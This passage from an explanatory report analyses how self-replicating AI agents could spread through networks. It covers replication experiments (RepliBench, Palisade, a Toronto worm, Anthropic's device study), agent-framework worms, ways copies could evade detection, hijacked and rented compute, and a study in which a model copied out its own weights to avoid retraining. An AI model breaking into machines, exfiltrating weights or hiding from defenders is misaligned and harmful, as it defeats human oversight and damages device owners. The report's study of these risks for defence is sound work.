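The fourth network consisted of 382 computers at a large company, with two computers linked if the same user had administrator rights on both. Nimda could also spread over these links, by copying itself from disk to disk. Protecting the best-connected computers would not have stopped the spread, because even the others had too many links. An AI agent that collected passwords would move through this kind of network, and it could switch to scanning or email if that route closed. Defenders therefore can't know beforehand which computers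 will be the hubs for its spread.

Defenders can still protect a hub when they find one. The proxy company IPIDEA was a kind of hub for Kimwolf. When IPIDEA closed the hole in its network, it blocked that route to millions of vulnerable addresses at once, without fixing the television boxes themselves.

### One attack or ten

A worm with a single attack can never infect more than the share p₁ of devices that are open to it. An agent that can use k different weaknesses fails only on devices that have none of them. If the weaknesses occur independently of one another, the share it can break into is

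P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ).

If a rogue AI agent can exploit ten weaknesses that each affect 5 percent of devices, about 60 percent of devices (0.95¹⁰) have none of them. The agent can break into the other 40 percent, eight times as many as a worm that exploits only one of the weaknesses. With 20 such weaknesses, the share rises to 64 percent. The Nimda worm was an early example of combining attacks, and Geer and colleagues count five vulnerabilities that it could use.

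If the agent can exploit ten weaknesses, closing one of them on every device reduces the share of devices it can break into only from 40 to 37 percent. Owners would have to close six of the ten to cut that share by more than half.

Weaknesses are rarely independent, however. An owner who ignores one update probably ignores others, and a router that its manufacturer no longer supports stays exposed to each new flaw. The more often weaknesses occur on the same devices, the fewer devices the agent can reach. Each weakness in the table below affects 5 percent of all devices.

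| How the ten weaknesses overlap | Share the agent can break into |
|---|---|
| No device has more than one | 50% |
| Independent | 40% |
| A fifth of devices have each weakness with a 17% chance, the rest with a 2% chance | 32% |
| A fifth of devices have each weakness with a 25% chance, the rest have none | 19% |
| The same devices have all ten | 5% |

Overlap also makes the weaknesses easier to remove. In the fourth row, replacing or disconnecting the neglected fifth of devices would remove every weakness, and in the last row a twentieth of devices would be enough. Variety reduces overlap, which moves a network towards the top of the table. If each weakness belongs to a different product and each device runs only one of those products, no device has more than one weakness, so each of the agent's attacks works on devices that the others can't compromise. For an agent with many attacks,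 a mixed network can therefore be easier to overrun than a uniform one with the same number of weaknesses per device.

It is unclear where real networks fall in this table. Garcia and colleagues counted flaws in products, as did Han and colleagues, but neither group measured how often several weaknesses occur together on one device. Guan and colleagues' prototype broke into about three quarters of a mixed test network, but the researchers had deliberately put vulnerabilities in it.

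Neti and colleagues conclude that diversity protects computers only if their vulnerabilities overlap far less than they do now. They suspect the software on each computer would have to behave uniquely. Even that might not be enough against an agent that could work out a new attack for each computer, though the agent would have to develop each attack from scratch.

### What variety still costs an agent

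More attacks don't necessarily let an agent break into devices faster. Suppose it tries its ten attacks on each device in turn until one works. It makes about eight attempts per device and breaks into 40 percent of devices, so each success takes 20 attempts on average. A worm with a single attack that works on 5 percent of devices also needs 20. If attempts take up most of the time, the agent can break into eight times as many devices as the worm, but no faster.

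A rogue AI can avoid futile attacks by first checking what software a device runs. This check also takes time, and in a mixed network the AI has to repeat it for almost every target, whereas in a uniform network it can reuse the attack that worked on the last machine. Slower break-ins lower the reproduction number, which gives defenders a better chance of pushing it below one.

Failed attempts can also expose the agent, particularly where artificial diversity makes them cause crashes. If each failure had a 1 percent chance of alerting someone who then acted, the average of 19 failures before a success would carry a 17 percent chance in total. This risk matters for an agent that needs days to spread, because people have time to respond.

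Variety in hardware is another obstacle. Hajime's operator needed separate versions of a small program for five types of processor. An AI model also needs supporting software that matches the chip, and software built for one maker's graphics processors often won't run on another's. A capable agent may be able to adapt the software, but until then the new machine is at best a thin device, even if it has enough memory and processing power to run the model. Hardware variety can therefore limit the number of full copies even where it does little to prevent break-ins.

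### Agent software as a new monoculture

Some computers now run AI agents that keep notes, exchange messages and act without waiting for a person. If many of these agents have the same weakness, they could form a monoculture across otherwise different devices.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested three open-source agent frameworks, the programs that connect a model to its tools and memory. Malicious text spread from agent to agent across all three without being adapted to each one. It needed no human help after the start and worked with the different models they tested. The paper shows that such spread is possible, but not how fast or far it would go outside the laboratory, because the tests took place in controlled settings and the paper doesn't give detailed success rates.

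Choosing a different framework would not have helped, because agents of all three kinds acted on text written by an outsider. The flaw that affected nine operating systems also came from a design they all shared. For a worm that spreads through text sent to agents, the vulnerable density could approach the share of machines that run any agent open to messages from strangers.

In such an outbreak, only instructions travel from machine to machine, and each victim's own agent and model carry them out. Because the worm doesn't have to copy model weights, it can spread to a laptop whose agent uses a model in a company's data centre. That company could cut off the infected agents, but nobody has such central control over models that run on their owners' machines.

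A popular open-weight model could also make it easier for a rogue AI to copy itself. Any machine that already runs the model has the hardware, weights and supporting software that an agent built on that model needs. The agent would still have to break in, but it would not have to send the weights, which might be perhaps a hundred gigabytes. If that transfer takes up most of the time the agent needs to spread to a new machine, these machines would be by far the quickest to take over.

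When most people use the same few agent frameworks, a few developers can protect many users at once. Zha and Wang also designed a defence that limits what an agent may do after it reads untrusted text. It blocked every attack they had demonstrated and still let the agents do ordinary work. Building such a defence into those few frameworks would protect far more machines than asking each owner to choose a less common framework.

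## What have experiments with self-copying AI agents measured?

To spread, an agent has to find a machine, break in, install a working copy and get that copy to attack the next target. Researchers first tested these skills one at a time, and in 2026 three groups tested most of the sequence together. All three groups gave every target a weakness or left it open. Their results therefore measure how well an agent copies itself once it reaches a vulnerable machine, but not how often it would find one.

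### The separate skills

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute ran seven leading models through RepliBench, its set of tests for the component skills of replication. The models did well at getting computing power, for example by navigating the websites of companies that rent out servers. They struggled to set up copies on those servers and keep access to them. In one of these tasks, an agent had to put a copy of itself on another machine in a network, and the copy then had to do the same.

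Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half of the tasks in 15 of RepliBench's 20 families, where a pass means at least one success in ten tries. By that standard, an agent with only a 7 percent chance per try passes about half of the time. But the standard suits this subject fairly well, because an agent that fails to take over a machine can often try again. (The abstract by Black and colleagues on the institute's website mentions 201 tasks, which is probably the number 20 with a footnote mark stuck to it.)

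The institute warned that an agent with all the component skills might still fail to combine them. Palisade Research tested the skills in combination in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which also reports that success in the institute's later tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

### Palisade: breaking in and installing a copy

Palisade's agents had to break into the second machine, whereas earlier experiments had given the AI access to it from the start. Each run used two sealed-off environments that shared one server but behaved like separate computers. The agent ran in one, and the other held a small web application with a single planted weakness. The researchers used easy versions of four kinds of weakness common in real applications, and left login details for the whole machine inside each application.

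The researchers gave the agent the target's address and told it to break in and install a complete copy of a model and its harness. They gave it no further help. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions.

| Model | Took control of the target | Installed a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 runs | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 37 | 6 (16%) |
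| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 35 of 36 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30 of 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 | 16 (33%) |

The rise from 6 to 81 percent in nine months came entirely from installing a working copy after the break-in, since Opus 4 already broke into every target. Opus 4.5 moved the weights in 32 of its 37 runs and started the program that serves the model in 26, but got an answer from the copy in only six. The models in RepliBench were also weak at setting up copies. The smaller Qwen model had more trouble breaking in than Opus 4 did, but it installed a working copy far more often.

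With 48 runs, Qwen3.6-27B's true success rate could plausibly be between 22 and 47 percent. The table also leaves out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 times and succeeded in 12 of the other 36, so its success rate is 33 percent without the refusals and 15 percent with them. Leaving them out makes sense for estimating what a determined person could do, because the researchers could often get past a refusal by describing the task differently, and anyone with the right skills can train the refusals out of an open-weight model.

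Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT installed copies of Qwen instead, so Opus 4.6's 81 percent is how often a very capable agent installed a less capable one.

### A chain across four countries

Palisade also ran Qwen3.6-27B on rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The agent in Canada received a single instruction. It broke into the American server, installed itself there and passed the instruction on. Its copies then did the same in Finland and India, each time using a different kind of weakness. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each.

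Each server already had the address of the next target, so no copy had to search for one. If every hop had the 33 percent success rate of the single runs, about one chain in 27 would complete three hops without a failed attempt. A single completed chain shows that successive copying is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

The larger Qwen model's results are a better guide to reliability over several hops. In the sealed environments, it installed a working copy in 19 percent of runs on the first hop, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. The targets also changed between hops, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean the copies got worse. On the second hop, the copies took control of the target in 94 percent of runs, more often than on the first hop, but then struggled to move the weights and start the model.

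### The simulator's 13,000 copies

Palisade published a simulator that extrapolates what would happen if agents could spread as effectively in the real world as in its experiments, according to The Decoder. The website Live in the Future reports that Opus 4.6 makes up to 13,000 copies in 12 hours in the simulation, a figure Palisade calls an upper bound.

The number matches a simple calculation in which each copy attacks a new machine every 45 minutes and succeeds 81 percent of the time. Each 45-minute round multiplies the number of copies by 1.81, so one copy becomes about 13,000 after 16 rounds. The calculation assumes an unlimited supply of targets, but growth on a real network would level off as vulnerable machines with enough power became scarce.

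In the experiment, Opus 4.6 made copies of Qwen rather than of itself, so the copies would attack the next machine with Qwen's abilities. Starting from one agent that succeeds 19 percent of the time, like the larger Qwen, the same 16 rounds would produce about 16 copies. At the smaller Qwen's 33 percent, they would produce about 100. To reach 13,000, an agent as capable as Opus 4.6 would have to copy itself, which would first require obtaining its own weights.

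### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues tested their worm on a larger and more varied network of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers) set up to resemble a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. The machines ran many versions of Linux and Windows, some more than ten years old. Every machine had at least one weakness. Some had known software flaws, including the one WannaCry used, and others had careless settings such as default passwords.

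The worm started from one machine and ran for seven days without help. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre GPU. The researchers repeated the experiment 15 times. Because the worm could alter its own code, they checked its logs against a direct inspection of every machine.

On average, the worm identified the weakness on 31.3 of the 33 machines, took over 23.1 and started a copy on 20.4. The longest line of copies, each made by the one before, averaged about five generations and reached seven in two runs. The worm took over an average of 70 percent of all 33 machines. The paper reports the share of the network taken over as 73.8 percent because it counts only the machines whose weakness the worm had identified.

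Three of the machines had weaknesses published in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took control of them in 41 of 67 attempts. The researchers had added public information about the weaknesses to its reference library, including instructions for exploiting two of the three. The result shows that an agent can use new instructions without retraining. Guan and colleagues say such a worm could exploit new weaknesses within hours of publication, but this test does not establish that, since somebody or something would have to keep the library up to date.

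### What held the worm back

Most of the worm's failures to spread came from failed break-ins. In an average run on 33 machines, it missed the weakness on about two, recognised the weakness but failed to exploit it on eight, and took over another three without managing to start a copy.

Only 44 percent of the worm's break-in attempts succeeded. In two thirds of the failures, the worm chose a suitable attack but made a mistake in carrying it out, such as a syntax error. In another quarter, it identified the right kind of weakness but not where on the machine to find it. Its success rate was highest, at 72 percent, when it tried to gain administrator rights on Linux machines it had already entered. The rate ranged from 34 to 49 percent for web applications, Windows administrator rights and attacks that relied on stolen passwords.

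The copies made up for many failures by trying again. If all the machines had been equally hard to break into, three attempts on each would have taken 82 percent of them. The worm held only 70 percent after a week, so some machines were probably much harder than average. At least four could be entered only with a password from another machine, so the worm had to take over some machines before others.

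The number of copies grew roughly in a straight line and then slowed, whereas Code Red and Slammer grew exponentially at first. One likely reason is that the worm gained no extra computing power when it captured a machine that was supposed to have a GPU. All 15 runs shared 30 GPUs, which allowed each run about ten requests to the model at a time, and by the end about 20 copies were sharing that limit.

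A real worm could take more or less time than the five days that the experimental worm took to reach half of the network. It might start with a single GPU, which could handle only three to six requests at once, so its first days could be slower than in the experiment. It could then speed up as it spread if it gained a GPU with every capable host.

Guan and colleagues separately tested whether the worm could start its own model on a captured GPU. Given administrator access, it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69 percent). Ordinary copies, which rely on a model running elsewhere, started in 94 percent of attempts on the same machines. The worm had ready-made tools for installing itself, which may explain why it did much better at this stage than most of Palisade's agents.

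In the 15 main runs, every copy's requests to the model went through the first machine, so switching off that machine would have left all the copies without a model. The runs therefore did not test the paper's claim that the worm has no single point of failure.

One accident shows how hard such a worm could be to remove. In a run that the researchers excluded from the results, they had mistakenly packed the test network's administrator passwords with the worm's code. The worm found the passwords and spread much faster than in the other runs, which suggests that breaking in was the slowest step. After 80 hours the researchers stopped every copy except one they had overlooked. That copy still had the passwords and spread through the network again.

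### Anthropic: small devices and small models

The worms in both of these experiments needed data-centre GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a worm could work without them. Anthropic based its warning about smart ovens and TV boxes on this study.

In one experiment, researchers gave a model with 9 billion parameters the task of getting an AI model to run on nine kinds of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. If a model this small can adapt to unfamiliar hardware by itself, variety in hardware will protect devices less than it did against botnets like Hajime.

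A second test, described in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), measured whether AI models could spread through a closed network of eight cloud machines, each imitating an Android device. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the full copying cycle. Five trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and four successes would not be surprising even if the true rate were 40 percent.

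The devices had an open port, or network entry point, that required no login, so the agent didn't have to break in. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound for this reason. The model directing the spread also ran on a separate server, because the imitation devices were too small to run it. In another test, the researchers needed 15 TV boxes working together to run a 26-billion-parameter model, which ran very slowly.

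The Dispute Index also records reactions to the study. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux version Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had set them up to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for when AI gains important new abilities.

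Kurtzer is right that spreading through access that was left open isn't hacking. A worm that depends on a separate server also has a central point that somebody could switch off, whereas Anthropic warned of a worm without one. His objections don't affect the hardware test, though, where the 9-billion-parameter model was meant only to get a model running. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers acknowledging the gap: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

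### Will small models catch up by the end of 2026?

Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The researchers roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

A model of that size had already copied itself on server hardware. In Palisade's tests in May, Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, broke into a server and installed itself in a third of its runs. But it worked on a powerful GPU with common software, and Palisade split the task between two agents so that neither lost track of it. Small models are therefore closer to being able to copy themselves on ordinary servers than on the unfamiliar devices in Anthropic's study.

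Palisade's results also support the idea that small models are improving quickly. Qwen3.5-35B never installed a working copy in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size, Qwen3.6-35B, did so in 4 of 31. These samples are too small to estimate a rate of improvement.

Even if the forecast comes true, a worm that runs entirely on household devices would need a small model that is capable enough, fits on those devices and runs fast enough to be useful. Models that fit on one cheap device are still much less capable than larger ones. Saxton tried a model with one billion parameters on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, giving it three rules and a list of three household devices it could control. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. One evening with one model is weak evidence, and a model nine times that size might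 do far better, but it would also need several times as much memory and computing power.

### The three experiments compared

The table covers the three experiments from 2026. RepliBench isn't in it because it tested the skills separately.

| | Palisade (May) | Toronto worm (June) | Anthropic (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | one at a time, address supplied | 33 mixed machines on one open network | 8 imitation Android devices |
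| Density of planted weaknesses | 100% | 100% | 100%, with no login required |
| Where the model ran | on each new machine, for Qwen | on shared servers outside the test network | on a separate server |
| Hop time | 30 to 60 minutes | up to about 1.4 days per generation, calculated | none measured here; the authors expect real devices to take days per doubling |
| Success | 81% of runs for Opus 4.6, 33% for Qwen3.6-27B | 44% of break-in attempts; copies on 62% of machines after a week | all 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials |
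| Defences | none | logging, but no antivirus or active firewall | Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps |

The hop times are not directly comparable. Palisade's agents each attacked one easy target, while the Toronto worm had to examine unfamiliar machines and often failed before it succeeded. The worm's 1.4 days per hop is the length of the seven-day run divided by the average of 5.1 generations, and it includes time spent waiting for the shared model.

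When every machine is vulnerable, an agent spends almost no time searching. Mirai, by contrast, could break into perhaps one internet address in 14,000. Five of the Toronto network's 33 machines also stood in for capable hosts, and every target in Palisade's experiment was a capable host. Palisade's researchers think the main obstacle to replication in the real world is probably finding servers that are reachable, exploitable and equipped with a suitable GPU, but they did not test this.

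The lack of defences also matters, but its effect is harder to estimate. A firewall might block the first attack without stopping the agent from trying another. Security software could detect a failed attempt and reveal the agent before it succeeded. Guan and colleagues' worm made so many mistakes that it would probably have set off many alarms, although a worm built for stealth might make fewer attempts.

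### Criminals or rogue AI

Palisade's director warned that the world is approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI (The Guardian, 2026). Cybersecurity experts responded that the test environments were simple and that the models produced enough network traffic for defenders to detect. Specialists cited by Live Science were more worried about criminals who use AI agents to automate known hacking techniques.

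The two sides disagree less about the evidence than the headlines suggest. In its paper, Palisade treats release by humans as a danger in its own right and says a rogue AI would face extra obstacles. For example, a leading model would have to get its own weights out of its developer's servers and might need a lot of specialised hardware to run them. A criminal, by contrast, could download Qwen3.6-27B and rent a suitable server for one or two dollars an hour.

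There is also much less evidence that an AI would start to spread on its own. Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm had been instructed to spread. The AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as the models' ability to replicate improved.

Models have tried to copy themselves in some experiments designed to provoke such behaviour. Palisade cites a study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus copied its own weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials. The researchers had first trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5 percent. Palisade argues that companies are now training models to pursue long-term goals, and that a model with such goals has reasons to avoid being switched off. The replication experiments don't test this prediction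 about future models.

The experts are therefore probably right that human misuse is the more immediate danger, but misuse could also lead to a rogue AI. Robert Morris apparently could not stop his worm after he released it in 1988, and a criminal who released a self-copying agent might lose control of it in the same way. The agent would then be rogue even if it had never tried to escape.

AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic originally listed it among the abilities that would require stronger safeguards, but had removed it from that list by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a model's release. These changes don't show that the danger is small, and in Palisade's tests the ability improved sharply over the same period.

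### How visible would the copying be?

Moving the larger Qwen model's 119 gigabytes of weights leaves traces, as do scanning a network and suddenly running a GPU at full power. Palisade accepts this but points out that its agents moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy differently. A defender looking for one fixed pattern could miss many of the copies. In some runs, the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, without any suggestion from the researchers. The machine hosting the new copy then receives a large file from a well-known site, and the attacking machine sends very little.

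Companies that use AI servers regularly move models between them, so a transfer of this size would be least unusual on the machines best suited to running a large model. It would be much more suspicious on an office computer, but few office computers could run the model.

Palisade also compares its 30 to 60 minutes per copy with the ten days that companies typically take to detect an intrusion. This comparison probably overstates how long detection would take, because the ten-day median includes intruders who worked quietly, and an agent that scans the network and copies huge files is easier to notice. Still, a defender who noticed the first copy within a few hours could be too late to stop the second or third.

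The Toronto design needs fewer large transfers, because only machines with a GPU receive the weights. The other copies send questions to the model, which creates traffic that defenders could look for. Guan and colleagues did not build their worm to hide, and it also left regular patterns in its connections and reused passwords on many machines.

Smaller models would make the transfers harder to spot. The one-billion-parameter model that Saxton used is a 768-megabyte file. A 9-billion-parameter model compressed in the same way would be around 5 to 7 gigabytes, about as much data as a household uses to stream a film or two. Defenders who rely on the size of a transfer would have little chance of noticing one that small in a home's ordinary traffic.

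## How much computing power could an AI gain from hijacked devices?

Two million hijacked devices can flood almost any website with traffic, but they would give an AI surprisingly little computing power. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman's study compares a botnet the size of Kimwolf, made up mostly of cheap TV boxes, to about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, the number in five ordinary AI servers.

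### What a model needs from a machine

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the machine has to read weights from memory and calculate with them, so it needs enough memory to hold the weights and enough memory bandwidth to read them quickly.

The size of the weights in bytes is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the file) times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model with 26 billion parameters takes up 52 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Compressing it to 4 bits each reduces that to 13 gigabytes but lowers its quality somewhat. The model also needs working memory for the text it is handling. Saxton had about 3 gigabytes to spare on the 4-gigabyte board that runs his lights, and even a model with 4 billion parameters needed an estimated 3.6 gigabytes. Most cameras and home routers have far less memory than that board.

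Bandwidth sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / gigabytes read per token.

Many recent models use only part of their weights for each token, which reduces the data they have to read from memory. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips can read 64,000 gigabytes per second. The GLM-5 model needs about 21 gigabytes per token, so the server can generate at most about 3,000 tokens per second for one user. Saxton's board generated 13 tokens per second with a 0.77-gigabyte model file, so it read about 10 gigabytes per second, or 1/6,400 of the server's rate.

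A large model can run outside a data centre. *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* (Downing, 2026) describes a home-built server that runs Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at 3.11 tokens per second. The server uses two gaming graphics cards and a discontinued type of Intel memory. But at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and very few home computers have enough memory to hold them.

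The density of capable hosts is the density of vulnerable devices multiplied by the share of them that can run the model. Suppose one internet address in 14,000 is vulnerable, as with Mirai, and one vulnerable device in 1,000 can run the model. One address in 14 million would then lead to a capable host, or about 300 on the whole IPv4 internet. More devices can run a smaller model, so it would have more capable hosts on the same network.

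### Fifteen TV boxes

Zhou and Freeman got around the memory limit by splitting one model across several devices. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each, for about $55 apiece, and ran a compressed version of Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B on them. This model has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token.

A model calculates in stages called layers. Each box handled two layers and passed its result to the next box over a local network, according to *Claude团队又搞事* from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The researchers split and installed the model themselves, so the test shows that the hardware can run it but doesn't show whether an AI could set it up.

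The 15 boxes together generated 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 tokens a day. Downing's home server ran a model more than a hundred times as large at eight times the speed.

Slow processors and the work of passing results along probably caused most of the boxes' delay, rather than memory bandwidth. At 0.39 tokens per second, each token takes 2.6 seconds, or 0.17 seconds per box. If the weights were compressed to 4 bits, a box would have to read only about 0.13 gigabytes in that time. Saxton's board could read that much in a little over a hundredth of a second, though the boxes may have slower memory.

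At speeds like this, an AI would also take a long time to copy itself. 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026) reports an estimate that a 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to get a model running on one new target. The researchers calculated this from the boxes' measured speed and the amount of computation the task required in tests.

### From 15 boxes to two million

Two million boxes in groups of 15 would make about 133,000 groups, each running one copy of the model. At 0.39 tokens per second each, the copies would together generate 52,000 tokens per second. But 量子位 and others report a total of 80,000, which would require 0.6 tokens per second from each group.

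量子位 gives the measured speed and the total but not the calculation connecting them. The total may assume that each group of boxes works on a second piece of text during idle time. 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026) points out that the boxes in a group spend most of their time waiting, because each can start only when the one before it has finished. Using that time for a second text would increase the group's total output, though it wouldn't finish any single text faster. Filling all the idle time could raise the total from 52,000 tokens per second to as much as 780,000, a fifteenfold increase, so reaching 80,000 would take only a little overlap. The higher total could also come from assuming faster boxes or better software.

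The gap makes little difference to the conclusion. If 80,000 tokens per second equal 40 H100s, at 2,000 each, then 52,000 equal 26. Both H100 counts may overstate the botnet's computing power. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second, and the Gemma model needs about 2 gigabytes per token at 4 bits, so one H100 could generate roughly 2,000 tokens per second for a single user. Data centres usually have each chip serve many users at once, so it reads the weights once for many tokens. An H100 used that way can generate several times as many tokens per second, so the botnet would equal correspondingly fewer H100s.

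The number of copies is misleading for the same reason. If an agent normally works at 50 tokens per second, all 133,000 copies together would process only as much text as 1,600 agents running at that speed.

### What the extrapolation leaves out

The 15 boxes shared a local network, but few households own that many, so a group of hijacked boxes would have to span many homes. If each hand-over between boxes took an extra 0.05 seconds over the internet, each token would take 0.75 seconds longer, and the speed would drop from 0.39 to 0.30 tokens per second.

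A group also stops working when any of its boxes goes offline, unless another box takes over. Half of Hajime's copies disappeared within 5.6 hours. If TV boxes dropped out at the same constant rate, a group of 15 would have an even chance of losing one within 22 minutes, and would have to replace about 50 during a 28-hour installation. TV boxes may well stay online longer than Hajime's devices did, and an AI could choose the most reliable ones. But it would still need spare boxes, and 爱范儿 says software for split models has to handle such dropouts.

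A better small model could have a much larger effect in the other direction. If a model fitted on a single box and ran at the 13 tokens per second that Saxton measured, two million boxes would generate 26 million tokens per second, over 300 times the estimate for the split model. Their combined memory bandwidth would equal that of about 6,000 H100s. The model Saxton ran has only one billion parameters and is almost certainly too weak to break into anything. But the figure of 40 H100s assumes that 15 weak devices have to share one model, so it would be badly out of date as soon as a capable model fitted into 4 gigabytes.

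Even 40 H100s would be enough for some kinds of harm. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates how much computing power several AI-assisted attack campaigns would need. Ten V100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign, and together they have less memory bandwidth than three H100s. According to the study, nobody has fully shown that models small enough for such hardware could carry out the attacks.

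Forty H100s would be very little for a rogue AI the size of the largest models. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's compressed weights fill 18 of them, and 40 chips could hold two copies in total.

### A few capable hosts for many thin devices

The AI could avoid splitting a model across weak devices by using the Toronto worm's design, which runs the model only on captured machines with a GPU. Devices without a GPU send prompts to those machines. The prompts and responses are short pieces of text, so any home internet connection can carry them.

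In this arrangement, the number of capable hosts limits how many thin devices can be active at once. In the Toronto experiment, about 20 copies shared ten simultaneous requests to the model, and a single GPU could handle three to six requests. One GPU could therefore support roughly 6 to 12 copies. An AI with 100 GPUs could keep 600 to 1,200 copies busy, whether it had hijacked ten thousand cameras or two million. Keeping all two million cameras busy would take at least 170,000 GPUs.

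A device with little computing power could instead run a weak model that queries a stronger one only when it gets stuck. Zhou and Freeman tested a similar setup by giving Qwen3.5-9B access to Claude Opus 4.8 as an adviser. It didn't help, because the small model often couldn't identify the right question, according to 爱范儿. Notes from earlier attempts worked better, raising the small model's success rate at getting a model running from 45 percent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 percent in later ones. So the strong model probably has to direct the work itself, which makes the AI more dependent on capable hosts.

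Defenders should therefore secure the machines with strong chips first. If ten of a network's 170 vulnerable devices can run the model, patching those ten means an intruder could still break into the other 160 but couldn't run its model on any of them. Patching ten of the 170 at random would, on average, secure fewer than one of the machines that can run it. These machines are also easier to protect than TV boxes, since many belong to organisations with IT staff, who can install patches and would notice a GPU running at full power overnight.

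This order of priority has limits. A neglected camera may offer a way into the GPU server's network, and stolen passwords can open a fully patched server. An AI that loses its capable hosts could also connect its weaker devices to a model running elsewhere.

### Where the strong chips are

The table shows how many machines of each kind would match 40 H100s. The last two rows are based only on memory bandwidth, assumed to be 3,350 gigabytes per second for an H100 and 936 for an RTX 3090, the gaming card in Downing's home server.

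| Kind of machine | Number that would match 40 H100s |
|---|---|
| Off-brand TV boxes in groups of 15 | about 2 million |
| Gaming computers with one RTX 3090 | about 143 |
| Servers with eight B200 chips | about 2 |

One gaming computer thus has about as much computing power as 14,000 TV boxes. If one in every 14,000 devices in a Kimwolf-sized botnet were such a computer, those 143 machines would double the botnet's computing power. The total number of hijacked devices is therefore a very poor measure of how much thinking an AI could do with them.

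Servers that run open-weight models are an obvious target. Some owners leave theirs open to the internet without a password, so a stranger can use the model without breaking in. The number of open servers doesn't show how much computing power they offer, because many run small models on ordinary processors. A thousand open servers with one RTX 3090 each would equal about 280 H100s. If only a tenth of them had that card and were online half the time, they would equal about 14.

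Clusters for training and running AI are rarer than other networked devices but much more useful to an intruder. Their management software is built to start programs on many machines at once, so one weak login can give access to hundreds of chips. A cluster could also have the memory and fast internal links that the largest models need.

Criminals have hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money by doing huge numbers of calculations. These mining botnets show that stealing processing power can be worthwhile, but they are a poor guide to how much of it an AI could use. Each machine in a mining botnet can work on its own, so even a weak device adds a little, and losing a device removes only its own share. A device too small to run the AI's model by itself adds nothing unless it can join a group of devices that run the model together, and then one device dropping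 out can interrupt the whole group.

### Renting instead of stealing

In 2024 the AI evaluator METR published a threat model for "rogue replication", in which AI agents earn money illegally and spend it on computing power to run more copies of themselves. The team disagreed about how large the population of copies could become.

If an H100 rents for two dollars an hour, the 40 needed to match the computing power of a botnet of two million TV boxes would cost about $700,000 a year, or 35 cents per box. Botnet operators already sell access to the internet connections of hijacked devices. An AI that earned more than 35 cents a year from each box this way could rent more computing power than the boxes themselves would supply. The density of vulnerable devices would then still matter, but mainly because of the income they could bring in.

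Cryptocurrency would make the money easier to spend. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that being able to acquire cryptocurrency is practically the same as being able to acquire resources in general, because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services. Some tests of self-replication therefore check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

How much computing power an AI could pay for depends mostly on its income. At about $2 per chip-hour, $100 million a year would rent about 5,700 H100s running around the clock. But the AI would have to earn that money in competition with human criminals, who can use the same models and don't need to hide from everyone. A rental company could also ask for identification, freeze the account or switch the machines off. Buying hardware would avoid the rental company, and *Small models, big threats* found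 that ten V100s cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. But the AI would still need a human accomplice or a deceived employee to plug them in.

An AI would not have to rent hijacked devices from a provider, and their owners may not know that anything is wrong. Hijacking and renting also work well together. An AI could rent enough chips to run its model and use hijacked devices to hide where its requests come from, to earn money, or to restart the model elsewhere after a provider closes its account.

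### Agents of a few kilobytes

Some agents do not need their own weights. They consist of instructions and notes in a few text files, and they send every query to a company-hosted model. Their harness may be publicly available. To copy itself, such an agent only has to transfer a few kilobytes, about the size of the Code Red worm, and start the harness on the new machine.

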